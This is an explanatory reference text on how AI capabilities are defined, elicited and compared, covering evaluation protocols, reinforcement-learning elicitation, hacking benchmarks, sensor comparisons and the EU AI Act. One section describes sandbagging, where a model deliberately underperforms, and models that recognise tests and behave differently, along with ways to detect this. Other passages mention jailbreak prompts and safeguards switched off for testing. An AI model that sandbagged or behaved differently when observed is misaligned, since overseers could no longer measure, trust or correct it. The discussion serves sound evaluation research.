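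Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The trial therefore doesn't show that the models were useless, though it does make a very large effect unlikely for those novices and those models. The models are now more than a year old, and current ones are much more capable, so the results don't show what a novice could do today.

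Leading models had already outperformed experts on tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, and Hong and colleagues chose the models for their high scores. Several things may explain why the results didn't match those scores. Experts write the questions in such tests, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Some of the work also depends on skills that are easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Two-fifths of the participants who had models never uploaded a picture of their work. But those who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at keeping cells alive, so lack of use can't be the whole explanation.

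A simple calculation shows how a high score can go with a low success rate. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 90% of the time when someone asks the right question, a novice asks the right question half the time, and the novice then carries out a correct answer successfully half the time. If each step is needed and there is only one attempt, the chance of success is:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.225$$

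A perfect model would raise this figure only to 0.25, while a novice who always asked the right question would double it. Real users may do better because they can try again and check answers against other sources. Either way, the score is only one of the three numbers.

Coalition logic doesn't resolve this either. A novice and a model have a joint strategy for nearly any laboratory task that human hands can do, because some series of questions, answers and movements would complete it. In practice, it matters whether the novice would find that series and what the novice could have done without the model. Five people in the trial completed the core sequence with only the internet, so succeeding with a model doesn't by itself show that a person needed the model.

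## When a trained model has a capability

A language model may fail a question with one prompt and answer it correctly with another, so its score on a set of questions depends partly on how testers ask them. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition that allows for this. They start from the conditional analysis, on which an agent can do something if trying would lead to success, and replace trying with something testers can check in a machine.

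### What to ask, and what counts as the model

Harding and Sharadin use the term *query* for each circumstance in which a model could show a capability, and they give each query a success condition. For the capability to add two-digit numbers, one query is the pair 23 and 34, and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum.

Testers can choose queries that are poor evidence of the capability they want to measure. In Harding and Sharadin's main example, testers want to know whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and each vase is a query. If they showed him Yuan vases instead, his score would be evidence of his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds were similar enough. The queries should also resemble those the model will receive in use. For example, a test of a model that will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies should include many such reviews.

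Someone has to turn a query, here the numbers 23 and 34, into an input, such as the text "What is 23 + 34?" The rule for doing this is a *prompting strategy*. It is part of the *background conditions*, the features of a test that don't count as part of the model. Kevin's background conditions include the lighting and how long he gets with each vase.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set by training. Together these define a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Other software splits the user's text into tokens, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. Commercial products add hidden instructions, filters and sometimes programs that run code the model writes. Harding and Sharadin count all of this as background conditions.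 They also don't count the hardware as part of the model, whereas the ontologists who define capabilities as dispositions hold that a program has capabilities only in combination with a machine.

They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and suggest treating a feature as part of the model if testers keep it fixed in every evaluation. Testers do vary prompts and sampling methods, and some have raised scores on a set of abstract puzzles just by splitting the text into tokens differently. If engineers chain many model calls together in a complicated program, the whole program may be best regarded as a new model.

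Official testers seem to draw the boundary in a similar place. When the US standards agency NIST reported on several models' hacking abilities, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their "maximal capabilities", although the public versions keep the safeguards on. But the rule has an odd consequence if a company never lets anyone test its model without a filter. The filter then becomes part of the model, which could then lack a capability that an identical model elsewhere has. It would be better to ask what testers could vary, even if no one has varied it.

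### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin think that any definition of a model's capabilities should meet three requirements. One is *reliability*. They imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. It could print a correct proof of any theorem that has one, but hardly anyone would say it can prove theorems. So a single success is weak evidence of a capability, and the model should succeed across a range of queries. How reliable it must be depends on the capability. For example, a developer may worry about a model that produces hate speech even once.

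The definition should also distinguish *competence* from *performance*. Kevin doesn't lose his eye for vases when he is distracted or the lights are dim. Language models do better on many tasks when the prompt contains worked examples, and some jailbreak prompts get answers to questions that a model otherwise refuses. Harding and Sharadin think the capability stays the same in these cases and only its expression changes.

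A model can also fail at one step of a task because it got an earlier step wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, deals with this by changing what the model receives. It defines a model's capability at step $X_i$ as:

$$\text{Cap}(X_i; a) = P\big(X_i = 1 \mid do(A = a)\big)$$

Here $X_i = 1$ means that the model gets the step right, and $a$ describes whether testers leave the earlier steps to the model, supply correct results for them, or supply false ones. Suppose a model has to read two prices from a photographed receipt and add them. If it gets the total right half the time unaided but 95% of the time when testers supply the prices, its main weakness is reading the receipt.

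The remaining requirement is *non-coincidence*, which means that a success doesn't count if the model was really doing something else. Kevin might get every vase right because he has memorised these particular vases, or because he picks out the most worn ones and the forgeries happen to be in the worst condition. Similarly, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's answer of 57 is right but isn't evidence that it can add. Outputting 57 when asked for a random number between 50 and 60 isn't evidence of that either.

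This happens in real tests. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of its success came from three rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on sentences designed to break these rules. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs. A shortcut is a problem only if it fails in some possible case. Harding and Sharadin would say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had a rule of thumb that worked for every vase.

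### Success when the model "tries"

According to Harding and Sharadin, machine learning researchers mostly work with a version of the possibility analysis:

$$M \text{ can } \varphi \iff \exists B:\ M \text{ reliably does } \varphi \text{ across the queries under } B$$

Here $M$ is the model, $\varphi$ the task and $B$ a set of background conditions. The definition allows a model to fail under some conditions and still have the capability, but it doesn't rule out coincidence. A prompting strategy can be any rule that turns queries into inputs. One such rule computes each sum and turns the query into an instruction to repeat the result. With this rule, every model that can copy a number counts as able to add.

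Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition, and call the result the conditional analysis of model abilities:

$$M \text{ can } \varphi \iff \exists B:\ \text{across the queries under } B, \text{ it reliably holds that}$$
$$\text{if } M\text{'s output is best explained as directed at } \varphi, \text{ then } M \text{ succeeds}$$

They say as shorthand that a model "tries" to do a task when this is the best explanation, without claiming that the model has intentions.

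A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different, which suggests a *perturbation test*. Testers check that the output changes when they alter something that matters to the task, and stays the same when they alter something that doesn't. If a model answers "what is 23 + 34?" by adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?"

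The model instructed to output 57 fails this test, because it still outputs 57 when the tester changes 23 to 24. The model that picks a random number will probably fail too, because its answer will probably change when the tester replaces "+" with "plus". If it picks evenly from the eleven numbers from 50 to 60, its answer has a one in 11 chance of staying the same. With two such rewordings, the chance that it stays the same both times falls to one in 121, so using several rewordings makes the test more reliable.

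### The five-step protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and write many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps under each.
3. Put every query to the model.
4. Discard the outputs that aren't attempts, using a test chosen in advance.
5. If the model reliably succeeds in its attempts under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. Otherwise it doesn't.

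Suppose we ask a model to compute 200 sums. It refuses to answer 50, and for another 30 it gives a wrong number that changes when we reword the question. We don't count these 80 as attempts. Of the remaining 120, 108 are correct, so the model succeeds in 90% of its attempts. An ordinary benchmark would give it 54% (108 out of 200).

We then repeat the test with two other prompts. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help partly by showing a model which task to attempt, whereas a request to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. With invented numbers, the results might be:

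| Prompt | Attempts at 200 sums | Correct attempts | Success per attempt | Success per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 120 | 108 | 90% | 54% |
| With worked examples | 190 | 171 | 90% | 85.5% |
| "Reason step by step" | 120 | 117 | 97.5% | 58.5% |

If we require 95% reliability, the model has the capability because of its results in the bottom row. The worked examples would score highest on an ordinary benchmark because they produce the most correct answers.

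Someone who uses a model through a website can usually change only the prompt. To find out what the model can do for such a user, Harding and Sharadin keep the other conditions fixed and use only queries and perturbations that could arise in that setting. A model that has memorised every query it will receive there then has the ability in that setting, though not in general. Similarly, Kevin could work for an auctioneer who sold only vases Kevin had seen before.

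### Few attempts, or none

Suppose the model attempts only four of the 200 sums and gets all four right. Its success rate is 100%, but a model that succeeds in half its attempts would do this well one time in 16. The four may also be unusually easy. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries.

The same problem affects the 90% in the larger example. If the model had also attempted the other 80 sums, its total score could have been anything from 54% to 94%. The 90% is a good estimate of that total only if those 80 sums were about as hard for the model as the 120 it attempted.

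Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks all of a model's harmful outputs. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model keeps the general ability to produce such outputs but lacks it in that product. The filter *masks* the ability, as packing foam masks a glass's fragility. This seems right, since anyone who got hold of the parameters could run the model without the filter.

Training that discourages harmful answers is a harder case. In one common method, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind these people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually makes the model attempt harmful answers less often but leaves its capability to produce them intact. They point out that the training changes the parameters very little, that the usual methods penalise large shifts in the model's outputs, and that a suitable prompt or some further training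 can easily undo the effect.

But suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt ever led the model to attempt hate speech. The model would seem to have lost the ability. Yet its success rate under the protocol would be zero out of zero, and the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. The conditional analysis has the same problem with a man in a coma.

Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt a fix from Mandelkern and colleagues, who require that some act leading to success be practically available to the agent. For a language model, they suggest measuring an act's availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. The perfectly trained model would then lack the ability, because every such output would be extremely unlikely. However, this makes capability depend on propensity, since an act becomes less available whenever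 a model becomes less inclined to perform it. Someone would also have to decide how unlikely an act must be before the model counts as unable to perform it.

### When the test for attempts goes wrong

The perturbation test needs changes that matter to the task and changes that don't. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that for some tasks, every change matters. In translation, almost any change to a sentence may call for a different translation. A tester could reword only the instruction, but that checks much less. Creative tasks are also hard to test, because a model that is really trying to write a poem may write a different one each time. We would have to decide whether two outputs were the same in the respects that matter, which is harder than comparing two numbers.

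The test can also discard genuine failures. In the example of the 200 sums, we threw out 30 wrong answers because they changed when we reworded the question. Suppose the model was adding in those cases but made a different mistake each time. It made 150 real attempts and got 108 right, so its true success rate was 72%, and the protocol's 90% was too high. Correct answers are more likely to stay the same after rewording, because a sum has one right answer and many wrong ones. Choosing the test in advance stops testers from picking one that suits them, but it doesn't remove this bias. Identifying attempts from the model's written working, or from what happens inside it, would help.

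Harding and Sharadin also recommend looking inside a model when its behaviour alone can't show what it was doing. If two capabilities would produce the same outputs under all conditions, no perturbation can distinguish them. They think understanding a sentence and merely tracking which words occur together may be such a pair.

### Whatever some prompt or a little training brings out

On a simpler view, a model can do whatever some prompt, or a modest amount of further training, gets it to do reliably. This view doesn't require a test of whether the model is trying, but it needs limits on how much help the prompt or training can give. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability more simply still, as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. That is convenient for deciding what data to train on next, but it would count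 a model that consistently refuses as incapable.

A reasonable limit is to require one short prompt that works for all the queries. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a short prompt can't contain that many sums. If a model adds nearly all of them correctly with such a prompt, most of the answers must come from the model rather than the prompt. Testing it on new queries would guard against memorised answers. With these two precautions, the simpler view excludes most of the coincidences that worry Harding and Sharadin, and it never discards a failure. Its weakness is that testers may not find the right prompt, whereas with the conditional analysis they can learn something from a prompt that the model only sometimes responds to.

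Further training needs a limit too, because enough of it could teach a model almost anything. Lewis could speak Finnish only in the sense that he could have learned it, so he could not have worked as a translator. Harding and Sharadin hold that further training produces a new model, so the new model's behavior is only indirect evidence about the old one. They consider it good evidence if the extra training used very little computing power compared with the original training. They also suggest that the amount of computing power needed could measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

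Time and money are background conditions as well. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra gained control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so with a one-day limit it would have failed at least half of its runs. The institute noted that better supporting software, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. A wrongly configured router had also given the models an easier start than the testers intended. The older model's failures therefore show only that it couldn't do the task under those conditions, whereas a single success shows that a model has some way of doing it.

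### Did training elicit the skill or create it?

When a model improves after further training, it may have gained a new capability or only become more likely to use an old one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call training *elicitation* if it makes outputs more likely that the model could already practically produce, and *creation* if it lets the model practically produce outputs it couldn't before. The word "practically" matters because a language model, like UNIFORM, gives some tiny probability to almost any text. Whether a model can practically produce an output depends on how many outputs someone has the resources to sample and how they search among them.

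Developers often use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving far from the original, or *base*, model. Li and Liu give the best possible result of such training as:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that the base model gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, $q$ is the probability after training, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

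Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns nothing, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^5$, or about 148. If the base model was right 1% of the time, the new model will be right 60% of the time. If the base model was right once in a million tries, the new one will be right only about once in 7,000, and a probability of zero will stay at zero.

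Before training, a base model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time already has a 47% chance of giving at least one right answer in 64 samples. Li and Liu therefore count the jump from 1% to 60% as elicitation, though it would look like a new skill on a test that allows one answer per question. They also count training as elicitation when it only makes the model more consistent at something it already does most of the time, such as following a format.

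Some results are out of reach of ordinary sampling because they need a long series of unlikely steps. Maisy, for example, has almost no chance of guessing the ten-digit combination to her safe. If the dial clicked at each correct digit, she could find the combination in at most 100 turns. Li and Liu argue that training can create a capability in a similar way if it rewards good intermediate steps, saves partial solutions or lets the model use tools. They think this matters more than whether developers train with rewards or with examples to imitate, since the examples may come from a stronger model or a long search.

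Recent experiments mostly suggest that short training with rewards elicits capabilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do almost as well as its version trained by reinforcement learning if researchers choose only the first two tokens of its answer. Two tokens can't contain much of a solution, so most of the skill must already have been in the base model.

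A model that solves a problem once in 64 tries doesn't solve it reliably, though. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sets two thresholds for a model's chance of solving a problem. The model has a stable capability above the higher threshold, and a solution is practically impossible below the lower one. On the 29 problems, the base model was right in 23.5% of single tries on average, which is too often to be lucky guessing but too rarely for most people to call the model capable.

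Harding and Sharadin count the sampling method as a background condition, so we could say that the base model is capable if it may try 64 times and keep the right answer. But then something has to recognise the right answer. On the simpler view, even UNIFORM would pass every test if it had a perfect answer key and unlimited tries. The conditional analysis excludes UNIFORM, because UNIFORM's outputs don't depend on the question. A fairer method would be to accept the most common of the 64 answers, which requires no answer key.

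There is also evidence that training can create new capabilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that accuracy rose from 30% to 41% when training continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, and concludes that long training can add real but modest improvements in reasoning. The debate goes back to a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues, recounted in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), that base models catch up with their trained versions when both may give many answers. One explanation is that a problem the model never solves earns no reward, so the model can't learn from it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum overcomes this limitation. It counts a capability as created if the trained model solves problems that the base model couldn't solve with the same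 large number of samples.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 internal features that had no detectable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. This suggests that training built something new inside the model. It doesn't quite show creation in Li and Liu's sense, because a new feature might only make common an output that the base model already produced occasionally.

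### Models that underperform or recognise a test

Testers in 2025 and 2026 also had to allow for models that sometimes recognise a test, and for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The perturbation test doesn't reliably detect sandbagging. Suppose a model is given sums and deliberately makes every answer one too high. Its answer changes from 58 to 59 when 23 becomes 24, and stays at 58 when we reword the question. The test therefore counts the model as trying to add, and the protocol records 200 failed attempts, although the model has to work out each sum to be wrong by exactly one.

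A score far below chance can reveal that a model has the ability being tested. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that answered at random would get about 25 right, and its chance of getting none right would be about one in three trillion. A score of zero would therefore be strong evidence that the model could identify the correct answers and avoided them. This method would not detect a model that deliberately scored about 25.

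Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a sandbagging model still has the capability if it would succeed under some background conditions. But it may succeed only when it sees no sign of a test, and testers may find that hard to arrange. They can make a test look like ordinary use, or train the model briefly on correct answers. If the training raises its score much faster than it would for a model learning the skill from scratch, the model probably already had the skill.

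Recognising a test doesn't by itself make a model less capable, and it makes a measurement of capability less accurate only if it causes the model to do worse. Recognition matters more when testers want to know a model's propensities, because a model may behave well in a test and differently elsewhere.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also try to keep a model from gaining a capability. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and whose parameters it planned to publish. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed that hacking skill rose steadily with this extra training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement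 learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code that the model chooses. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that a similar version without the removal scored 90.5% and the released model scored 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

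The removal doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. A model passed a task if it succeeded within three attempts, so the pass rate fell less than it would have with one attempt. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to about 43%. The released model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, so most of that improvement didn't depend on the material Moonshot removed. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, puts the released model's hacking ability only a few points below that of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark.

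Whether the released model "can hack" therefore depends on the reliability we require. If we require 80%, both versions can, but if we require 90%, only the version without the removal can. The scores also don't distinguish failed attempts from tasks the model didn't really attempt, whereas Harding and Sharadin's protocol would.

On the simpler view, we would also have to consider what a little further training could bring out, and anyone with the published parameters can train the model further. A useful experiment would be to train the released model briefly on security tasks and measure how much computation it took to reach 90.5%. If it took very little, the removal would have made the skill only slightly harder to get.

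## When one agent is more capable than another

Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks, and its predecessor Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. These scores don't show that the newer model can do everything the older one can, though it is natural to call it the more capable hacker. The 19% of tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed could in principle include more than half of those that Kimi K3 solved. That would be surprising for two versions of one model, but less so for models from different companies, or for a person and a machine.

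### Doing everything the other can do

On the strictest comparison, one agent is at least as capable as another if it can do everything the other can. Fix a list of tasks, and let $\text{Can}(a)$ be the set of those that agent $a$ can perform. Then:

$$a \succeq b \iff \text{Can}(b) \subseteq \text{Can}(a)$$

Rankings of this kind are hard to dispute, but many pairs of agents can't be ranked this way. Among the kitchen robots of Martorana and colleagues, TIAGo has every capability on the list, so it ranks above the HSR, which can't pour, and the UR3, which can't open a cupboard. But the HSR can open cupboards and the UR3 can pour, so neither ranks above the other.

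The problem gets worse as the list of tasks grows. Suppose two agents each have an even chance of being able to do any given task, independently of the rest. With $n$ tasks, the chance that one of them can do everything the other can is:

$$2\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^n - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

If two agents each have an independent 50% chance of being able to do each task, the chance that one can do everything the other can is 34% for six tasks but only 0.6% for 20. Real abilities tend to go together, so we can usually rank more pairs than this. Still, if two agents can't be ranked on a list of tasks, adding more tasks won't change that, and it can make other pairs impossible to rank too. For example, if the list includes crawling through a cat flap, a robot too large to fit can't rank above a small one that fits.

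When tasks have scores instead of a pass or fail, one agent *dominates* another if it scores at least as high in every case. Goodwin defines "at least as successful" this way, with one case for each starting condition. He notes that such a relation doesn't rank two agents when each is sometimes better than the other, which he expects to be common because most agents give up performance in some cases to gain it in others.

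### An agent less capable than itself

Goodwin also compares what two agents' effectors would allow. As in his definition of "capable", the effectors stay fixed while we imagine other sensors and controllers. Let $C$ stand for a controller together with its sensors, and let $V(C,E,s)$ be the score that it achieves with effectors $E$ from starting condition $s$. For Goodwin, the first agent is at least as capable as the second if:

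$$\exists C_1\ \forall C_2\ \forall s:\ V(C_1,E_1,s) \ge V(C_2,E_2,s)$$

In other words, some controller for the first agent's effectors does at least as well from every starting condition as any controller for the second agent's effectors.

This fails for a simple guessing game. A robot presses one of two buttons, marked "heads" and "tails", before a coin lands. It scores 1 if it guessed right and 0 if it didn't. In Goodwin's framework, the result of the flip is part of the starting state, but no sensor may reveal it before the coin lands. So there are two starting states, and the robot can't tell them apart.

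By Goodwin's definition, this robot isn't at least as capable as itself. The controller that always presses "heads" scores 1 if the coin is going to land heads, and the one that always presses "tails" scores 1 if it is going to land tails. A single controller would have to score 1 in both states to do at least as well as both of these, but any controller presses the same button in both states, so it scores 0 in one of them. Giving the robot its own coin to flip wouldn't help, because the two coins would land differently in some starting states.

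The rule that hides future events causes this problem. If the coin had already landed under a cup, we could imagine a controller whose sensor sees through the cup, and that controller would be right every time.

Goodwin's relation does get some cases of this kind right. For example, the best that a robot with only the "heads" button can do is always press "heads". The two-button robot can do that too, so it counts as at least as capable. Oddly, the relation can rank the two-button robot against this inferior robot but not against an identical copy.

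### A match for each controller

The definition demands one controller that does as well as all of the second agent's possible controllers at once, although the second agent can only use one of them at a time. It should be enough for each of them to have a match:

$$\forall C_2\ \exists C_1\ \forall s:\ V(C_1,E_1,s) \ge V(C_2,E_2,s)$$

This repair and the proofs below are this reference's own, not Goodwin's.

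Under the repaired relation, every agent is at least as capable as itself, because each controller is its own match. The relation is also transitive. If agent A is at least as capable as agent B, and B is at least as capable as agent C, then A is at least as capable as C. For any controller of C, B has a controller that does at least as well from every starting condition, and A has one that does at least as well as B's from every starting condition. So A has a match for every controller of C.

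Whenever Goodwin's relation holds, the repaired one holds too, because a controller that does as well as all of the second agent's controllers is a match for each of them. The two relations agree if the second agent has a single controller that is best from every starting condition, because a match for that controller does as well as all the rest. They can differ only when different controllers are best from different starting conditions, as in the guessing game.

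Under the repaired relation, if the first agent is at least as capable as the second, its expected capability is also at least as high, whatever the probabilities of the starting conditions. Take the controller that gives the second agent its best average. The first agent has a matching controller that does at least as well from every starting condition, and therefore at least as well on average.

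### The robot and the submarine

The repair doesn't help when each agent is better than the other at something. In Goodwin's example of the crashed aeroplane, a walking robot can recover the flight recorder only on land and a submarine only at sea. He gives no scores, but if the robot's best possible score were 10 on land and 0 at sea, and the submarine's were 0 on land and 8 at sea, neither would dominate the other.

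We can still compare their expected scores if we know the probability $p$ that the aeroplane came down on land. The robot's is $10p$ and the submarine's is $8(1-p)$, so the robot is ahead when:

$$10p > 8(1-p) \iff p > \tfrac{4}{9}$$

If $p$ is below 4/9, the submarine is ahead, and at 4/9 the two are tied. An airline could reverse the ranking by changing its routes, even if neither machine changed. The ranking also depends on how we score a recovery at sea against one on land. If we doubled the submarine's score to 16, the robot would be ahead only when $p$ was above 8/13.

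A walking submarine that scored 10 on land and 8 at sea would dominate both. A clumsier one might score 9 and 7:

| Agent | Land | Sea | Expected score, $p = 0.4$ | Expected score, $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Submarine | 0 | 8 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Clumsy walking submarine | 9 | 7 | 7.8 | 8 |

The clumsy machine does not dominate either specialist, since each beats it in one place. But it has the highest expected score for every $p$ between 1/10 and 7/8. Most people would call it the most capable of the three, which suggests that we usually use "more capable" to mean something like a higher average rather than dominance.

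### Agents that differ only in their sensors

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly when one sensor is at least as good as another for every purpose. Let $P(x \mid s)$ be the chance that the first sensor gives reading $x$ in state $s$, and $Q(y \mid s)$ the chance that the second gives reading $y$. The second sensor is a *garbling* of the first if we could produce its readings by scrambling the first sensor's readings, without looking at the world again:

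$$Q(y \mid s) = \sum_x G(y \mid x)\,P(x \mid s)$$

Here $G(y \mid x)$ is the chance of turning reading $x$ into reading $y$, and it must be the same in every state.

The simplest form of Blackwell's theorem covers finitely many states and readings. It states that the first sensor allows at least as high an expected score as the second in *every* decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. A decision problem can have any set of acts, any scores and any probabilities for the states.

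One half of the theorem is easy to prove, because an agent with the first sensor can scramble its readings and then do whatever an agent with the second would have done. The other half uses the set of all ways of linking states to acts that the first sensor allows. Mixing any two of them at random gives another, so the set is convex. If the second sensor allows one outside the set, a flat surface can separate it from the set. The equation of that surface supplies the scores for a problem in which the second sensor does better.

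Suppose one sensor reports correctly whether a safe's digit is odd or even 90% of the time, and another does so 80% of the time. Reversing one in eight of the better sensor's readings, at random, gives a sensor that is right 80% of the time:

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{7}{8} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 0.8$$

The 80% sensor is therefore a garbling of the 90% one, and no task could favour it.

Suppose we compare a perfect odd-or-even sensor with one that shows whether the digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Both leave five possible digits, so with either the robot opens the safe one time in five. They also carry the same amount of information, $\ln 2$. But neither is a garbling of the other. If the task is to say whether the digit is odd, the robot succeeds every time with the first sensor and only 60% of the time with the second. If the task is to say whether the digit is high, these figures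 are reversed. We therefore can't rank sensors for all purposes just by how much information they carry.

Goodwin compares sensors only for a single task and only between agents with the same effectors. This comparison has the same flaw as his comparison of effectors, but here the flaw appears even without a hidden future event. If a robot can't see the safe's digit, always dialling 7 is best for one safe and always dialling 3 is best for another, so by his definition the robot isn't at least as perceptive as itself. Requiring a match for each controller fixes this too.

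Blackwell's theorem assumes that using a reading takes no time or computation. A sharp photograph of the dial may contain all the information in a printed digit, but a robot with a slow computer could still do better with the printed digit. The theorem also covers only a single reading followed by a single act, whereas most robots can move and look again.

### What makes a test fair

All of these comparisons require knowing how well each agent does, and for unlike systems that depends on how we test them. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that a fair test allows for each system's *performance constraints*, the obstacles that stop it from showing what it knows. For example, experimenters who compare how rats and people learn from rewards give rats water, children stickers and adults money. Different rewards let them compare learning fairly,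 which they could not do if they gave rats money too.

An alternative is to test every system under identical conditions. This takes little effort, is easy to repeat, and leaves testers little room to favour one system. HELM, a 2022 framework for evaluating language models, uses the same prompting strategy for every model, partly because its designers regard prompting as something users do.

Identical conditions may hold one system back more than another, and conditions that look identical may differ. For example, some image classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people could describe what they saw however they liked. The classifiers confidently labelled a pattern of noise a "crossword puzzle", which looked like a bizarre mistake. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.

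In another case, people could recognise an object from a small piece of a picture, but their accuracy dropped sharply once the piece shrank below a certain size. A machine's accuracy on the same pieces declined gradually, which seemed to show that it recognised objects differently. But the experimenters had picked the pieces to suit people. When Funke and colleagues used pieces determined by the machine instead, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

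Making allowances for an agent's physical limits can also confirm a difference in capability. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract for English, so their failure to speak it is weak evidence about their capacity for language. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but his failure to learn the grammar is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity.

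For language models, the conditional analysis of model abilities leads to a similar policy, since the background conditions under which a model succeeds needn't be the same for every model. Suppose two models get these scores on the same questions, and attempt all of them:

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Model B | 65% | 85% | 85% |

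A test with only the first prompt would put A ahead, and a test with only the second would put B ahead. If each model gets its best prompt, B is slightly ahead.

One objection is that this policy encourages testers to tailor a prompt until it does the task for the model, and in the extreme the prompt could contain the answer. Under the conditional analysis, however, only attempts count. A model that merely copies a sum from its prompt isn't attempting to add, as a perturbation test would show, so its success with that prompt isn't evidence that it can add.

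This reply deals with prompts that supply answers, but not with prompts that supply methods. If a prompt teaches a model how to carry digits, the model may really attempt the addition and yet succeed because of the lesson. Testers can limit this by requiring one short prompt for all the questions, with the same length limit for every model. They should also spend equal effort looking for each model's prompt, because otherwise the winner may just be the model they know best. Scoring the chosen prompts on new questions would guard against picking one that did well by chance.

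Whether to compare agents under the same conditions or under the best conditions for each depends mostly on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing a model for customers who phrase their requests in similar ways should test every model on those requests. Someone who wants to know which model a skilled user could do more harm with should look for the conditions under which each model performs best.

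*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's word for judging nonhumans by an inflated picture of human competence. A model that makes mistakes in long division should be compared with people doing long division by hand, who also make mistakes.

### The AI Act's "most advanced" models

European law now relies on a comparison of this sort. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models, such as large language models, pose "systemic risk". A model can fall into this class by having "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Recital 111*, from its online edition of the Act, defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded for the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for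 general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

The definition relies on an ordering twice, first to pick out the most advanced models and then to decide whether another model matches them. Dominance works poorly for both. The most advanced models would be those that no other model dominates, which would include a model that was best in the world at one obscure task and mediocre at everything else. Dominance also handles matching badly, since the clumsy walking submarine matches neither the robot nor the submarine, although it is the best choice in most circumstances. A model that was second best at everything could fall outside the definition for the same reason.

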